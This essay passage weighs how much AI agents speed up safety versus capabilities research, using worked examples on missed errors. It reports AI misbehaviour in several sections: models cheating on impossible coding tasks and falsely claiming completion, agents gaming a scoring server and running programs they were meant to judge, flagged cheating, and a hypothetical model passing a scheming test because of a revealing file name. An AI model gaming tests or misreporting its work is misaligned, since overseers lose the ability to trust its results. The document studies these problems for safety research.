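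An AI agent could write a program for this quickly. If it made the weights ten times too small, the program would still run and report a plausible rate of 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would not expose the mistake, because the sample would probably contain nothing harmful at either the true rate or the reported one. The researcher would have to check the calculation line by line or draw tens of thousands of samples.

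Labelling data for a safety test has a similar problem. Suppose an AI labels 10,000 answers, ten of which are harmful. It wrongly flags ten harmless answers and misses five harmful ones, so 99.85% of its labels are correct. A person can review the 15 flagged answers in a few minutes and remove the ten mistakes, but the measured rate of harmful answers will still be half the true rate. Finding the five missed answers means reading nearly all of the 9,985 that the AI didn't flag.

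Validating an evaluation means checking whether it measures what its designers intended. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name could behave well during the test, and its clean score would look like evidence of safety. Other AI systems can't yet take over this kind of checking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents were not good enough at locating hacks, and that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas.

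### The 40-hour week with missed errors

The earlier 40-hour week shows how much such errors can matter. An AI succeeded on 95%, 85%, 65% and 55% of the work in four eight-hour bands, and the researcher did a fifth by hand. Giving instructions and checking the work took a quarter of the time the delegated bands would have taken by hand. When the researcher caught every failure, delegating all four bands gave a speedup of 1.67x.

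Now suppose that a quarter of the failed work goes unnoticed, and that each unnoticed hour of it leads to eight hours of extra work later. Across the four bands, the AI fails on work that would take eight hours by hand. The researcher notices and redoes six of those hours. The other two add 16 hours. With the 16 hours already spent on instructions, checks and the fifth band, the week's work takes 38 hours, a speedup of 1.05x.

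| Researcher delegates bands above | Every failure noticed | A quarter missed | A quarter missed, timed only until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67x | 1.05x | 1.82x |
| 80% | 1.35x | 1.23x | 1.37x |
| 90% | 1.16x | 1.14x | 1.17x |
| 99% | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The 80% rule is now the best of the four. Delegating tasks in the 65% and 55% bands saved 5.6 hours when the researcher caught every failure, but now loses 5.6 hours. The break-even success rate rises from 25% to 73%. If the researcher misses a quarter of failures, the 80% rule beats the 50% rule whenever each hour of failed work that goes unnoticed loses more than four and a half hours.

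If a capabilities researcher has the same week of work but notices every failure, the two researchers get different speedups. When each uses the best rule for their own work, the speedups are 1.23x for safety and 1.67x for capabilities, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 0.74. If both delegate every task where the AI's success rate is above 50%, the ratio is 0.63. If an evaluator stops the clock when the researcher accepts the work, the ratio is 1.09, so safety research appears to speed up more. The AI's success rates are the same in all three comparisons.

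The safety researcher could also check the AI's work more carefully. If catching every failure doubles the time for instructions and checks, delegating all four bands takes 32 hours, including eight hours spent redoing failed work. The speedup is 1.25x, almost the same as the 1.23x from quicker checks and a stricter threshold.

### Why alignment research may be harder to check

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that m is likely to be high in alignment research, the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They focus on tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. They think capabilities research has fewer such tasks, because a capabilities researcher can train a model, measure it on a benchmark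 and try again. Alignment researchers can't always rely on the same trial and error, because it isn't safe to release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves.

They also expect reviewers to miss more of an AI's errors than of a colleague's. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a person is unlikely to make, such as the revealing file name, and can produce more work than anyone can read carefully. Some models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those rates may not apply to tasks that the models can do.

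Even sound results can lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may find no fault in any of them. Someone also has to check how the results fit together, and a speedup measured task by task doesn't include the time this takes.

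These are arguments about how errors could arise. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss in alignment research or compare that number with the number missed in capabilities research.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three groups by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Other work resembles ordinary science, where experts interpret experiments and test further predictions. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Much of a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use, falls into this last group.

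Carlsmith expects conceptual alignment research to be the hardest part to automate safely. Experimental alignment research looks about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, and often needs less computing power than capabilities experiments. Automating it could also help with conceptual research, because agents could run many experiments on ways of checking AI-written research.

### Safety work that tolerates failure

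Much of safety researchers' work is writing ordinary experiment code. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models can already write code for some alignment research, given a description and some human supervision. If the safety researcher spends half the week on work where every failure is detected, the speedup in the example rises from 1.23x to 1.42x.

An agent can be even less reliable when it is searching for a failure. A researcher who wants to show that a model can misbehave needs only one example. If each of an agent's attempts has an independent 2% chance of finding one, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of finding at least one, which the researcher can confirm by running the same prompt again. An agent that fails 98% of the time is useful here, although no one would trust it to certify that a model is safe. A search that finds nothing is much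 weaker evidence, because even under these assumptions the agent would miss a real flaw 13% of the time.

Safety researchers may also get a chance to correct their mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, still fears there will be too little time for that.

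This disagreement is about L, the time lost to a missed error. If an unnoticed failed hour leads to three lost hours instead of eight, delegating all four bands again gives a larger speedup than the 80% rule, 1.43x against 1.32x. If a missed error could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, lost hours are the wrong measure, and no time saving would justify an appreciable risk of one.

### Capabilities work that punishes errors

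Most AI research can probably tolerate a high failure rate. Many experiments yield nothing even when people run them, as the NanoGPT contributors found. An agent can run such experiments in an isolated environment with a fixed budget, and one large gain can make up for many failures. Reliability matters more when results build on each other, because one wrong result can undermine all the later ones.

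Errors can also be expensive in capabilities work. Suppose a fault in an agent's code ruins a week of training on 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that wastes $336,000, equal to 2,240 hours of labour at METR's assumed $150 an hour. Low success rates also occur outside safety research, such as OpenAI's 25% rate on inference and serving code.

Carlsmith replies that a team can try again after a failed training run but might not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case. A ruined training run is also often easy to notice, whereas a fault that makes a safety test report no problems may stay hidden.

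Kwa's view that some tasks need a 98% success rate is compatible with this, since the January 2026 note for METR does not single out safety research. In the 40-hour week, the break-even rate would reach 98% only if the average failure lost 37.5 times as long as the work takes by hand. If a quarter of failures go unnoticed, each unnoticed failed hour would have to lose about 147 hours. A wrong estimate of how often a harmful behaviour occurs could lose that much time if a company had to withdraw a model, but a wrong label in a pilot study almost certainly wouldn't.

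### Agents on machine-scored alignment problems

Most of the direct evidence on AI doing alignment research comes from problems that software can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that nine instances of Claude far outscored two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher. The two researchers tuned four published methods. The agents shared their findings on a forum and worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in total.

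Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct answers for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On coding problems, they were supposed to judge programs with the weak teacher's help, but they ran the programs instead. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. One of the two ideas they tested this way worked on both mathematics and code, and the other failed on code.

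Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This suggests that checking can be quick on a machine-scored problem, although they don't report how many hours it took. They expect methods to become harder to verify if agents optimise only for the score.

Other researchers have automated the repair of known failures. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains models to reduce problems such as political bias and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent outperformed the non-adaptive methods they compared it with.

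*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents could reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

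Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

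For a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each method. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. That is not a research speedup, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents' advantage also depends on whether average or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

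A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These scores measure large reductions in common failures, which is a looser criterion than showing that a failure is rare. If a model misbehaves in 30% of test cases, closing 96% of the gap leaves a rate of 1.2%. That is a big improvement, but still 120 times the 1-in-10,000 rate in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

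Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. An agent can fit up to 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours, but only one two-day experiment. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. This delay would not lower a research speedup, which counts only human time.

Another experiment applied the approach to a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training it in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimising for results on Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to look for bad behaviour. The final scores also came from Petri, so they are weaker evidence than scores from a test Sonnet 5 had not optimised for.

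In all of these experiments, people chose or built the tests. Suppose finding a training method takes a researcher 80 hours by hand and four hours with agents, a speedup of 20x. If the researcher must also spend 40 hours building and validating a benchmark in either case, the speedup falls to 120 ÷ 44, or 2.7x. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

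### Problems that experts judge

Agents have done much worse when experts judge their work, as with the evaluations that METR's staff found useless and the two papers that the original authors rejected. Designing evaluations is a central task in safety research, and the paper on language models' personas is also somewhat relevant to safety.

AI as Normal Technology reports that when AI reviewers criticised the two papers, the agents added caveats and continued in unpromising directions. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A safety team could not use such research to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare, because adding a caveat does not fix an experiment that used unsuitable data.

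The difference between these results has more to do with how people scored the work than with its subject. Agents did well on alignment problems with automatic scores, just as they did on TasteVal's machine-learning tasks. They did badly on open-ended questions, whether or not they concerned safety. This supports the argument that hard-to-check work gains less from AI, but it doesn't show that safety research as a whole gains less than capabilities research.

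No published study times safety and capabilities tasks under the same success criterion. OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That increase came from new hires and researchers who moved from other work, so it doesn't measure how much time AI saved researchers.

A matched study would also have to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Running it on both safety and capabilities papers would test whether errors in safety research are harder to catch.
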